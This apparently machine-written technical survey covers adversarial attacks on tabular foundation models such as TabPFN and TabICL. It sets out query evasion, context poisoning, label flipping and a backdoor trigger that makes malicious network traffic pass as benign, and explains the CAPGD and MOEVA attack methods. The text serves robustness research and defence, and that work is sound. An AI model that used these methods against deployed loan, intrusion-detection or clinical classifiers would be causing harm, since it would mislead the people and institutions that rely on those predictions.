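# Adversarial attacks on in-context learning, and defending a frozen model by tuning its context

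## In-context learning on tables and the places an attacker can act

In-context learning lets a model make predictions on a new task from labelled examples that the user supplies with the question, without changing the model's weights. Large language models made the method familiar, since they can often solve a problem after reading a few solved examples in the prompt. The method also works on tables, where there can be thousands of labelled rows. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the data a model reads to make the model predict wrongly. An in-context learner reads both the question and the examples when it predicts, so an attacker may try to change either. A defender can also change the examples, without retraining the model.

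### A loan table

Suppose a lender has four closed loans and one new application (the figures are invented).

| | Annual income | Loan amount | Late payments | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan 1 | 62,000 | 10,000 | 0 | yes |
| Loan 2 | 28,000 | 15,000 | 4 | no |
| Loan 3 | 45,000 | 8,000 | 1 | yes |
| Loan 4 | 31,000 | 20,000 | 3 | no |
| Application | 33,000 | 16,000 | 2 | ? |

The four closed loans are the context rows and the application is the query row. A conventional model such as XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, first fits its parameters to the closed loans and then applies them to the application, so the lender could delete the loans after fitting. An in-context learner instead takes all five rows as one input and returns a probability of repayment in a single forward pass (one run of the data through the network). Zeldes (2026) points out in *Closing the Context Gap*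 that such a model must process every labelled example again for each prediction, unless the operator has enough memory to cache intermediate results. The loans do not change the network's weights, so the same network can then predict survival from a table of hospital patients.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, write the model as

h(x | X_context, Y_context, θ)

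where x is the query row, X_context is a table of n rows and D features, Y_context holds the n labels, and θ stands for the weights. In the loan example n = 4, D = 3 and, with 1 for "repaid", Y_context = (1, 0, 1, 0).

The prediction can therefore change through x, the context, or the weights θ. Whoever submits the application controls at least part of x. X_context and Y_context come from the lender's records, so anyone who can write to those records can alter the context. The weights change only if someone trains the network further. A frozen model is one whose θ the defender cannot or does not change, perhaps because a vendor hosts it or because one copy serves many tasks.

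### TabPFN and TabICL

A tabular foundation model is a transformer that its developers have pretrained on many tables so that it can predict on a new one from context rows. Most of the security research concerns two families: TabPFN, now developed by the company Prior Labs, and TabICL, from a group centred on the French research institute Inria. Both groups pretrain on synthetic tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the recipe. A program draws a random causal graph, fills its starting nodes with noise, computes every other node from its parents, and then picks some nodes as features and one as the target. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, give the training objective for this kind of model:

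L(θ) = E[ −log q_θ(y_test | x_test, D_train) ]

Here q_θ is the probability that the network assigns to an answer, D_train is the labelled part of a synthetic table, and the expectation E runs over the tables that the program can generate. The network takes the labelled part as input and predicts labels for the remaining rows, and the loss is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. The objective measures accuracy only on unattacked tables, so any robustness that results is a by-product.

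Pretraining happens only once, and for TabICLv2 it required a moderate amount of computation. Training its network of around 28 million weights on about 35 million synthetic datasets took 24.5 days on a single H100 graphics processor. Some models also train on real data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) came with a variant that the company had tuned further on 43 real datasets.

The contexts that these models accept have grown quickly:

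| Release | Date | Context rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabICL | February 2025 | 500,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabICLv2 | February 2026 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000, 100,000 or 1,000 | 200, 2,000 or 20,000 respectively |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

These figures come from the models' developers, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review for lenders, describes such limits as soft. For example, Prior Labs designed TabPFN-2.5 for 50,000 rows, reported strong results up to 100,000, and uses the higher figure in its later reports. In *TabICL*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) presented the original TabICL as able to handle 500,000 rows, but it did not scale beyond 10,000 in experiments by Djilani and colleagues.

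Security experiments use much smaller contexts than the newest releases allow. Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 and the first TabICL using at most 10,000 context rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 rows each for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the newer TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, but with at most 2,400 rows. These results may not carry over to a context of a million rows, where ten bad rows are a far smaller share.

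According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the two families also turn context rows into predictions differently. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote over the context labels, while TabICLv2 behaves roughly like a comparison with the average row of each class.

How a vendor distributes a model also affects what attackers and defenders can do. Anyone can download the weights of the core model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), though the licence bars production use without a commercial agreement. An attacker who downloads them has θ and lacks only the context. Prior Labs offers two enhanced variants, Plus and Thinking, only through its own interface and enterprise contracts. A customer using the hosted interface cannot retrain the weights but still chooses which rows to send.

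### Attacks on the query and on the context

An evasion attack changes the query row at test time. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a small vector added to x, such that

h(x + δ | X_context, Y_context, θ) ≠ h(x | X_context, Y_context, θ)

with the size of δ below a limit ε. On tables a further condition applies. The altered row must obey the rules of its domain, which Djilani and colleagues collect in a set Ω. The applicant in the example might ask for 15,000 instead of 16,000, but cannot report a negative income, and if the table also held a monthly instalment, that figure would have to move with the loan amount. An image has few rules of this kind, which is one reason why attacks designed for images need adapting before they say much about tables.

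Context poisoning leaves the query alone and corrupts X_context, Y_context or both. The attacker may relabel rows, edit their features, insert new ones, or influence which rows enter the context at all. Poisoning is an old concern for trained models, and what in-context learning changes is the timing. In a conventional system a forged record does nothing until the next training run. Alparslan considers an attacker who can write to the data source from which the context comes, and there the forged record acts at the next prediction that includes it. The same property helps the defender, who can delete the row from a live context and be rid of its influence without retraining. (If the operator caches the processed context, both the forgery and the deletion presumably wait until someone rebuilds the cache.)

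Poisoning can aim to degrade a model's predictions in general or to change a single decision. Alparslan's attack aims to make the model mislabel one chosen row while leaving all other predictions unchanged, so that the attack can't be detected from overall performance. This counts as targeted poisoning in the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with the context taking the place of the training data.

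A backdoor requires access to both the context and later queries. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some context rows and gives those rows the label they want. Later queries that contain the trigger should then receive that label, while other queries should be unaffected. Nassiri and colleagues built a deliberately crude version for network traffic. They set a few standardised features to 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled the rows "benign". They class the backdoor as an attack on the context because the association between trigger and label comes from the context, even though a later query must contain the trigger.

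Their paper organises attacks along three dimensions. Attack stage is whether the attacker changes the context or changes the query at test time. Label consistency is whether the attacker assigns false labels ("dirty-label") or keeps the true ones ("clean-label"). Distributional realism is whether the attacker introduces artificial patterns or uses only genuine rows. The attacks are classified below according to their descriptions.

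| Attack | Stage | Labels | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Context | False | Genuine features |
| Backdoor | Context | False | Artificial trigger |
| Context selection | Context | True | Genuine and unaltered |
| Evasion | Test time | Query has none to alter | Altered features |

Context selection is the most restricted of these. The attacker can only favour certain real, correctly labeled rows, in this case those unusually close to the opposite class, so a check for forged labels or odd values would find nothing wrong. Alparslan's attack uses an exact copy of the target row with the wrong label, so its features are entirely realistic. The table does not include context rows with altered features and true labels, a combination that a defender can also use.

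### Attack budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without an attack budget, the statement of what the attacker may change and spend. For the query, the first item is the radius ε. Under the L-infinity norm, no single feature may move by more than ε:

max_j |δ_j| ≤ ε

Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change:

√(δ_1² + … + δ_D²) ≤ ε

The same number can therefore describe very different attacks. If all three features of the loan table move by 0.5, the change has an L2 length of about 0.87. If 75 features move by 0.5, the length is about 4.3, and one of the traffic datasets used by Nassiri and colleagues retains that many. The size of an attack also depends on how the features are scaled. Nassiri and colleagues measure ε in standard deviations of each feature, vary it from 0.05 to 0.50 under L-infinity, and let the attacker change every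 feature. They accept that some of the resulting rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. Djilani and colleagues enforce domain rules and allow the attacker ε = 0.5, but use ε = 0.3 for the adversarial examples that the defender generates.

The attacker's effort also matters, because a model that withstands 10 iterations of an attack may still fail after 200. Djilani and colleagues run 10 iterations of CAPGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the model's loss while repairing any broken domain rules. Their stronger attack, CAA, adds 100 iterations of MOEVA, a genetic search.

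Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything the prediction depends on. For an in-context learner, that means the context rows as well as the weights, and Djilani and colleagues assume both are known as the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the altered row on a substitute model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the target's output probabilities, which requires querying the target but no access to its weights or gradients. If the weights are public, an easier surrogate is the same network with a different context. Djilani and colleagues tried this with a tenth of the true context and with fresh rows from the same population.

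On the context side, the attacker's budget consists of the share of rows they control, how much they can change each one, and whether they can relabel them. Nassiri and colleagues corrupt 0.5% to 20% of 2,000 rows, or 10 to 400 rows. Alparslan replaces one to five rows, at most 1.2% of the smallest context. His attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but must have write access to the data and know the target's feature values before the prediction. Calling this budget smaller or larger than that of a white-box evasion attack would be misleading, because an applicant who can adjust a loan request usually cannot edit the bank's records.

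### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones. For poisoning attacks, Nassiri and colleagues measure clean accuracy using unaltered queries and the corrupted context, because a successful backdoor should leave that figure almost unchanged. They measure the backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, which is how often the model classifies malicious rows containing the trigger as benign.

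Djilani and colleagues use "robust accuracy" in a narrower sense. They attack only the test rows whose true label is positive, and report the share that the model still labels positive:

(1/N) Σ_i [ h(x_i + δ_i | X_context, Y_context, θ) = 1 ]

This is recall on the positive class. If a model finds 70 of 100 positive rows before an attack and 30 afterwards, its clean recall is 70% and its robust accuracy is 30%. Recall ignores false alarms, so a model that called every row positive would score 100% under any attack. A gain in this measure therefore counts as a gain in robustness only when reported with a second figure, either for the negative class or for overall clean performance.

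The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which lets the model practise on attacked inputs. It is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( h(x + δ | X_context, Y_context, θ), y ) ]

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is compared with the true label y. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging permitted change to each query, in practice by running an attack such as projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. This procedure is called adversarial fine-tuning when it is applied to a tabular foundation model, and it can't be used on a frozen model because it changes the weights.

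The notation suggests a way round. Djilani and colleagues keep the same objective but hold θ fixed and minimise over the context instead. With Δ for a table of small changes to the context rows, the problem becomes

min over Δ of E[ max over δ of L( h(x + δ | X_context + Δ, Y_context, θ), y ) ]

The labels stay true and only the features change, which is the combination missing from the table of attacks. If the weights are fixed, the defender may be able to train the context instead. The defender could add Δ, choose which rows to include, replace some rows with attacked copies, or learn artificial rows.

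A handful of forged rows can redirect a prediction, which suggests that a defender can also gain some influence over predictions by changing the context. The defender has many values to adjust, since 10,000 rows of the credit dataset that Djilani and colleagues use, with 28 features each, contain 280,000 values, compared with about 7 million weights in the TabPFNv2 classifier. But the defender's task is harder than the poisoner's. A poisoner who wants one wrong answer needs one context that produces it, whereas the defender needs a single context that gives right answers for all queries and every permitted δ. This is possible only if the frozen weights can already produce those answers from some context. The defender must also choose the context first, because a white-box attacker reads the finished version, including Δ, before choosing δ.

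## How a frozen model turns context rows into a prediction

When the weights are fixed, editing the context can change a prediction only through the computation the network already performs on its context rows. Researchers have found simple rules that approximate this computation for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and an exact formula for a much smaller transformer. In all three models, the prediction depends on how the query compares with the labelled rows, but the models differ in how much a single row can influence it.

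### TabPFNv2 as a weighted vote

A transformer passes information between parts of its input through attention. In attention between rows, a layer computes a similarity score between the query row and each context row, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. TabPFNv2 treats every cell of the table as a separate input. It has twelve blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and each combines attention between rows with attention between columns.

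Biloš and colleagues approximate the model's predictions using only the row attention at layer 9. Their rule adds up the weights of the context rows that carry each label:

p(c) = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_i α_i^(h) · 1[y_i = c]

A layer runs H attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and here H = 6. The weight that head h gives to context row i is α_i^(h), and 1[y_i = c] equals 1 if that row has label c and 0 otherwise.

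Suppose a lender's context holds five closed loans with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 again means "repaid". Their weights, averaged over heads, are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. Loans 1 and 3 have label 1, so the vote for repayment is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, and the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

Several measurements suggest that the answer emerges at layer 9. Researchers fit a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to a layer's internal values to test how easily the answer can be read from them. Across 49 classification datasets, probe accuracy averaged 0.47 at layer 8 and 0.78 at layer 9, compared with 0.85 for the full model. On the same datasets, the shares from the layer-9 vote correlated with the model's probabilities, with a mean r of 0.89. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), an earlier interpretability study, also found that the correct answer emerges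 inside the network before the final prediction head.

Layer 9 also has the sharpest row attention on all 49 datasets, meaning it concentrates its weight on the fewest rows. The paper reports a mean maximum weight of 0.925 and a mean entropy (a measure of spread) of 1.756. That entropy is too high for the average head and query to put 0.925 of the weight on one row. The maximum therefore probably describes the sharpest heads, and the typical vote is likely spread across more rows.

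Concentrated attention does not prove that a model relies on it. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, switched off individual attention heads in the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but only one noticeably affected the predictions when switched off. This is a caution about inferring reliance from attention. It does not contradict the account of prediction as a vote among rows, because they studied attention between features, and only on two synthetic tasks.

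Biloš and colleagues therefore replaced the layer-9 attention weights with uniform ones, so that every context row counted equally whatever the query. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what a model would score by always choosing the most common class. The main text presents this among its results for 49 datasets, but an appendix gives the same two figures for a panel of ten. The appendix also reports that accuracy fell to about 0.42 when they disabled the feed-forward network in any single block. Attention at layer 9 is thus necessary but not sufficient for the prediction.

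The vote also depends on how the model has learned to measure similarity. Distance between the raw features explained on average only 22% of the variation in the layer-9 weights, while distance between the model's internal representations at layer 8 explained 48%. The loan with the most influence on an application may therefore not be the one with the most similar raw features, and an attacker with access to the model will find the influential rows more reliably.

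### TabICLv2 as a comparison with class averages

TabICLv2 first compresses each row of the table into a single vector. Twelve further blocks then mix these row vectors, after the network has added the context labels. Biloš and colleagues found that a simple rule applied to the vectors from the last block comes close to the model's answers. The rule averages the vectors of each class,

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} z_i

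where z_i is the final vector of context row i and n_c is the number of context rows with label c. It then assigns the query, with final vector z, to the class whose average is closest:

predicted class = argmin over c of ‖z − μ_c‖

This reached an accuracy of 0.854 on the 49 datasets, compared with 0.864 for TabICLv2 itself.

No single layer has the role that layer 9 has in TabPFNv2. Making attention uniform in the last block lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and doing so in any two neighbouring blocks lowered it by at most 3.9 points on average. Accuracy dropped sharply, from 0.86 to 0.57, only when the researchers made attention uniform in all twelve blocks.

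The class-mean rule suggests that one bad row should do little harm. If an attacker adds a row with vector z_new to a class of n rows, the average moves by

(z_new − μ_c) / (n + 1)

so in a class of 1,000 rows it moves by about a thousandth of the distance to the new row. There are two reasons to doubt this. The labels enter before the twelve blocks, so a false label can change the vectors of other rows, including the query, as well as the average. The experiments also don't single out the class-mean rule. A vote among the five context rows nearest to the query, using the same final vectors, scored 0.856 and agreed with TabICLv2 slightly more often (94% of test rows against 92%). Under that rule, three nearby rows could decide the answer however large the class is. Accuracy on clean data can't settle which description is better for predicting the effect of a forged row.

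### How far the rules hold

Biloš and colleagues tested whether the two models use different rules by swapping the rules between them. The class-mean rule applied to TabPFNv2's internal representations scored 0.523, a loss of 33 percentage points. The attention vote applied to TabICLv2 scored 0.470, a loss of about 40 points.

| Model | Its own prediction | Attention vote | Class means | Newly fitted linear classifier |
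|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

Mitra is a third tabular foundation model, distributed with the AutoGluon software. It behaves more like TabPFNv2, although class means lose only 9 points on it.

The size of the losses depends on which layer the researchers took the vote from. They used the block with the sharpest attention, and when they instead chose the best-performing layer for each dataset, the loss on TabICLv2 shrank from 40 points to 26. In the earlier releases, class means also scored closer to the model than the vote did. On the first TabICL, which Djilani and colleagues attacked, class means scored 0.828 and the vote 0.590, while the model itself scored 0.852.

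Biloš and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a faithful rule. Among other conditions, its probabilities had to correlate with the model's at r = 0.85 or more, and its accuracy had to be within 3 percentage points of the model's. The vote met both thresholds on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2, and the class-mean rule met them on 43 for TabICLv2. The vote does worse as the number of classes grows. Its mean correlation with TabPFNv2's probabilities was 0.93 on tasks with two classes, 0.88 with three to eight, and 0.80 with ten. On some datasets of handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.71 to 0.76. Most of the security experiments on these models involve two classes, where the vote is most reliable.

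The paper says the vote does not fully qualify for Mitra because its accuracy is 4.5 points below Mitra's own. By the same measure, the vote doesn't qualify for TabPFNv2 on average either, since the gap there is 5.0 points. It qualifies for TabPFNv2 only if the claim is limited to tasks with fewer classes, where the appendix gives a gap of about 2 points.

In regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, TabPFNv2 spreads its attention more widely, with a largest weight of about 0.26 at layer 9. Making attention uniform at that layer lowers R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) from 0.79 to 0.59, a much smaller loss than in classification. For TabICLv2, the researchers found no simple rule that reproduces the predictions. The average of the ten nearest context rows came closest, with a correlation of 0.87, but its R² was only 0.57, compared with 0.81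 for the model.

Both rules also reproduce the model's predicted class much better than its confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.04 to 0.20 when the vote replaced TabPFNv2's own output, and from 0.04 to 0.46 when class means replaced TabICLv2's. Gradient-based attacks follow small changes in the loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, so an attacker who used one of these rules in place of the network could get the direction of those changes wrong.

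Biloš and colleagues present the rules as simple descriptions of the models' inputs and outputs, "not claims about internal computation". They value the rules partly for predicting failures, such as damage from relabelling the rows that attract the most attention or from erasing the distances between values. The study covers only modest contexts. The two rules agreed with their models about equally well at 1,000 and 1,500 rows, and the researchers excluded contexts so large that running the models becomes impractical. They also excluded TabPFN-2.5 and its successor because of their licences.

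### An exact formula for linear attention

For a small enough transformer, researchers can derive the prediction rule mathematically instead of inferring it from experiments. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with a single attention layer and no softmax, trained on random linear regression tasks. Each task has its own randomly drawn weight vector w, and every label is y = wᵀx. The network has to predict the label of a new x from N examples without seeing w.

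The input is a matrix E with one column per example. Each column stacks the features x_i on top of the label y_i, and the last column holds the query x with a 0 where its label should be. The layer computes

E + W_PV · E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N

where W_PV and W_KQ are the two matrices of trained weights, and the network's prediction is the entry that replaces the 0. Earlier work had shown that training from a suitable starting point keeps several parts of these matrices at zero. After multiplying out what remains, only one term is left:

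f(x) = (1/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ Γ x

The matrix Γ collects the remaining trained weights and stays the same from task to task. The model weights each label y_i in proportion to x_iᵀ Γ x, which measures how well example i aligns with the query x.

Take two examples, x_1 = (1, 0) with label 2 and x_2 = (0, 1) with label −1, and let Γ be twice the identity matrix. For the query x = (1, 1), both examples have x_iᵀ Γ x = 2, so f(x) = ½ (2·2 − 1·2) = 1. This is the right answer, since the weight vector that fits both examples, w = (2, −1), also gives wᵀx = 1.

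The formula gives the same prediction as a linear model trained on the context for one step of gradient descent, though the network's own weights don't change. The linear model's weights start at zero, and the direction that reduces its squared error on the N examples fastest is (1/N) Σ y_i x_i. One step in that direction, rescaled by Γ, gives a new weight vector, and applying it to x gives f(x).

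Linear attention's prediction resembles the vote in TabPFNv2, but without the limits that softmax puts on the weights. Softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so relabelling one row can never move the vote by more than that row's weight. In linear attention, the factor x_iᵀ Γ x can be negative or as large as the features allow, and the labels have no limit either. A single extreme row can therefore outweigh all the others, so an attacker can force any output by altering one example.

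The formula applies only to this simplified network. Anwar and colleagues used it to design attacks, then tried them on transformers with GPT-2's architecture that they had trained on the same regression tasks. The attacks made the transformers' predictions much worse but did not produce the values the attacker had chosen. The researchers conclude that the larger networks don't perform a single gradient step. For tabular models, the linear formula is therefore best treated as a simplified case that can be analyzed theoretically.

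### One mechanism for attacks and defences

In the lender's example, the vote for repayment can fall if the applicant changes the query slightly so that 0.10 of the weight moves from loan 1 to loan 2, or if someone with access to the lender's records changes the label of loan 1.

| | Loan 1 | Loan 2 | Loan 3 | Loan 4 | Loan 5 | Vote for "repaid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 (label 1) | 0.25 (label 0) | 0.15 (label 1) | 0.12 (label 0) | 0.08 (label 0) | 0.55 |
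| Query shifted | 0.30 (label 1) | 0.35 (label 0) | 0.15 (label 1) | 0.12 (label 0) | 0.08 (label 0) | 0.45 |
| Loan 1 relabelled | 0.40 (label 0) | 0.25 (label 0) | 0.15 (label 1) | 0.12 (label 0) | 0.08 (label 0) | 0.15 |

Both changes turn the prediction from "repaid" to "not repaid" by changing the sum of weights times labels. A rejected applicant would want the opposite change, which uses the same arithmetic. The query attack changes the weights, and it has to move weight between rows with different labels. Moving 0.10 from loan 1 to loan 3, which have the same label, would leave the vote at 0.55. Relabelling changes a label but not the weights. Editing the features of loan 1 so that it resembles the application less would reduce its weight, as the query attack does.

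With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the vote is V = Σ α_i y_i. If s_i is the similarity score of row i before softmax, then

∂V/∂s_i = α_i (y_i − V)

For loan 1 this is 0.40 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.18, and for loan 2 it is 0.25 × (0 − 0.55) ≈ −0.14. An attacker can therefore lower the vote by making the query less similar to loan 1 and more similar to loan 2. If one row already has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero. For example, it is about 0.02 for a row labelled 1 with a weight of 0.98 when the remaining weight is on rows labelled 0. A gradient attack then has only a weak gradient to follow, even though a larger change to the query might shift most of the weight to a different row.

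Linear attention has the same structure. Differentiating its formula gives the effect of each possible change:

- to a label: ∂f/∂y_i = (1/N) x_iᵀ Γ x
- to a context row's features: ∂f/∂x_i = (1/N) y_i Γ x
- to the query: ∂f/∂x = (1/N) Γᵀ Σ y_i x_i

The last line depends on the whole context, so changing the context rows changes how sensitive the model is to the query. A defender can therefore adjust this sensitivity while Γ stays frozen.

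Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that changing the context is more promising than changing the network's internal values. They tried to steer TabPFN-2.5 by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which can work on language models, but a vector computed from one set of rows barely changed predictions on another. They attribute this to TabPFN representing a task through attention that depends on the context rather than through a fixed direction, though they tested only one task.

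A defender can also shift the vote by adding context rows. Suppose the lender adds a sixth loan with the true label 1 that is as similar to the application as loan 1. Assume the other similarity scores stay the same, which is not quite true in a real network. The new loan adds 0.40 to the total weight before softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1, so the vote for repayment rises to 0.95 / 1.40 ≈ 0.68. After the same change to the query, loan 1 and the new loan each contribute 0.30 before rescaling, and the vote is 0.75 / 1.30 ≈ 0.58, so the attack no longer changes the prediction.

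But the new row also affects the vote on every other application. Suppose an honest applicant who will not repay happens to produce the same weights as the shifted query. The original five loans give a vote for repayment of 0.45, which is correct for this applicant, but adding the sixth raises it to 0.58 and makes the prediction wrong. A vote based on those weights must be the same for both applications, so the sixth loan can't correct the attacked prediction without also changing the honest applicant's.

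## Attacks on the query when the context is clean

An applicant who cannot change the lender's records can still attempt an evasion attack by changing the application, provided the altered row obeys the rules of its domain. Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with methods that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy designed, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, for conventional neural networks.

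### CAPGD

Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD) starts from a row that the model classifies correctly and changes it over ten iterations. Each change should make the model more wrong without breaking a rule. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn every rule into a penalty, which is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves further from obeying it. One rule in their credit dataset requires a loan term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. Its penalty is

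min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. The attack tries to increase the model's loss minus all the penalties:

L′(x) = L(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here y is the true label and the sum runs over the rules ω in the set Ω. In the version that Djilani and colleagues describe, one iteration is

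x_{t+1} = R( P( x_t + η_t · sign(∇L′(x_t)) ) )

The gradient ∇L′ measures how L′ changes with a small change in each feature. Its sign determines whether the attack raises or lowers that feature, and the step size η_t determines by how much. The original algorithm uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. If the new row lies outside the ε-ball, the set of rows within distance ε of the original, P maps it back into the ball.

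R is a repair operator. Some rules define one feature as a function of others, for example a monthly rate that must equal a total divided by a number of months. Small gradient steps almost never satisfy such an equation exactly, so R recalculates the feature. R also keeps each feature within its allowed range and type, and leaves unchanged those that the attacker cannot change. It does not enforce inequalities such as the one on open accounts; only the penalty discourages violations of these.

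The attack adapts its step size to its progress, starting at 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased L′, or if the best value of L′ has stopped improving at the current step size. To avoid getting stuck, the attack combines three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous move, and it runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point in the ball.

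Simonetto and colleagues removed these components one at a time. On a hospital dataset, TabNet, a neural network for tables, had a robust accuracy of 10.2% under the full attack and 42.3% without the adaptive step. Repair made a difference only on the credit dataset, where the network TabTransformer had a robust accuracy of 27.1% under the full attack and 38.3% without repairs.

### MOEVA and CAA

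MOEVA is a genetic search that needs only the model's output probabilities. It therefore also works on random forests and XGBoost, which offer no gradient to follow. The search maintains a population of altered copies of the row. In each iteration it creates 100 new copies by recombining and mutating existing ones, and 200 copies survive into the next. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

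- the probability that the model assigns to the correct class
- the distance between the copy and the original row
- the total penalty for broken rules

The search has three objectives, so it has no single ranking of the copies. A copy closer to the original can therefore replace one that fools the model, and a longer search can produce a weaker attack. On the credit data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 7.9% after 100 iterations and 10.5% after 1,000. When Simonetto and colleagues made the population ten times larger, more iterations always helped.

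The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) applies CAPGD to every row that the model classifies correctly, then applies MOEVA to the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. An attempt counts as a success only if the altered row obeys every rule, lies within ε of the original and receives the wrong label. In the original experiments, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows that MOEVA missed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 that CAPGD missed.

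The order saves time because the search is slow. Running 100 iterations with 100 new copies each takes about 10,000 predictions per row. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a tabular foundation model, the full attack took about an hour on average, and MOEVA used more than 90% of the computation.

### Results for TabPFNv2 and TabICL

Djilani and colleagues used three datasets. LCLD contains Lending Club loans, about 20% of which went unpaid. URL contains web addresses, half of them phishing links. WIDS contains intensive-care patients, 8.6% of whom died. The positive class in each dataset is the bad outcome, so the attacker starts with an unpaid loan, a phishing link or a patient who died, and tries to make the model miss the bad outcome. It is hard to imagine who would attack the hospital model this way, so WIDS is better understood as a test of sensitivity than as a realistic threat.

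Simonetto and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and an L2 radius of ε = 0.5. They ran both foundation models with one estimator instead of the usual four, so each prediction came from one preprocessed version of the table rather than an average over several. They found that this made no significant difference to clean accuracy, but they do not report whether it changes robust accuracy.

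The table gives recall on the positive class, in percent, before and after CAA. STG (Stochastic Gates) is a neural network that learns which features to use.

| Model | LCLD clean | LCLD CAA | URL clean | URL CAA | WIDS clean | WIDS CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
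| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

Both foundation models and XGBoost lose most of their recall on every dataset. TabPFNv2 keeps 15% of its clean recall on LCLD, 26% on URL and 44% on WIDS, while XGBoost keeps 15%, 17% and 44%. STG is much more robust than either. The four other neural networks vary widely. On WIDS, for example, recall under attack is 60.9% for one and 5.5% for another.

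The gradient attack, CAPGD, misses more adversarial examples on the foundation models than on the conventional networks. On URL, TabICL kept a recall of 82.9% under CAPGD alone, but only 20.2% when MOEVA, a genetic search, was added. Averaged over the three datasets, adding MOEVA lowered recall by another 22 percentage points for the two foundation models, compared with 5 points for the five conventional networks. Gradients seem to be less useful for finding the weaknesses of an in-context learner, and a test that relied on them alone would have greatly overstated TabICL's robustness.

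### The effect of a larger budget

Djilani and colleagues also varied the attacker's budget, ε. Recall fell somewhat when ε rose from 0.25 to 0.5. A further increase to 1.0 made almost no difference on LCLD and URL, but recall on WIDS kept falling, though more slowly.

This plateau probably reflects the limits of the attack. A larger ball contains every row in the smaller one, so the true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Domain rules could keep it level, since features that the attacker cannot change stay fixed at any ε. But the same rules applied when Simonetto and colleagues attacked conventional networks, and there a larger radius helped a great deal. On URL, increasing ε from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered STG from 58.0% to 16.1% and TabTransformer from 8.9% to 0.6%. (An appendix by Djilani and colleagues describes the trends for foundation models and conventional models as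 similar, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

Changing the length of the search provides more direct evidence. Raising MOEVA from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved robust accuracy on URL for both foundation models. It also lowered robust accuracy on WIDS but had no clear effect on LCLD. Because the main results use 100 iterations, the URL figures of 25.2% and 20.2% overstate how robust the models are. The researchers did not try more than 200 iterations. Running CAPGD for 20 iterations instead of 10 changed little, except for TabICL on WIDS.

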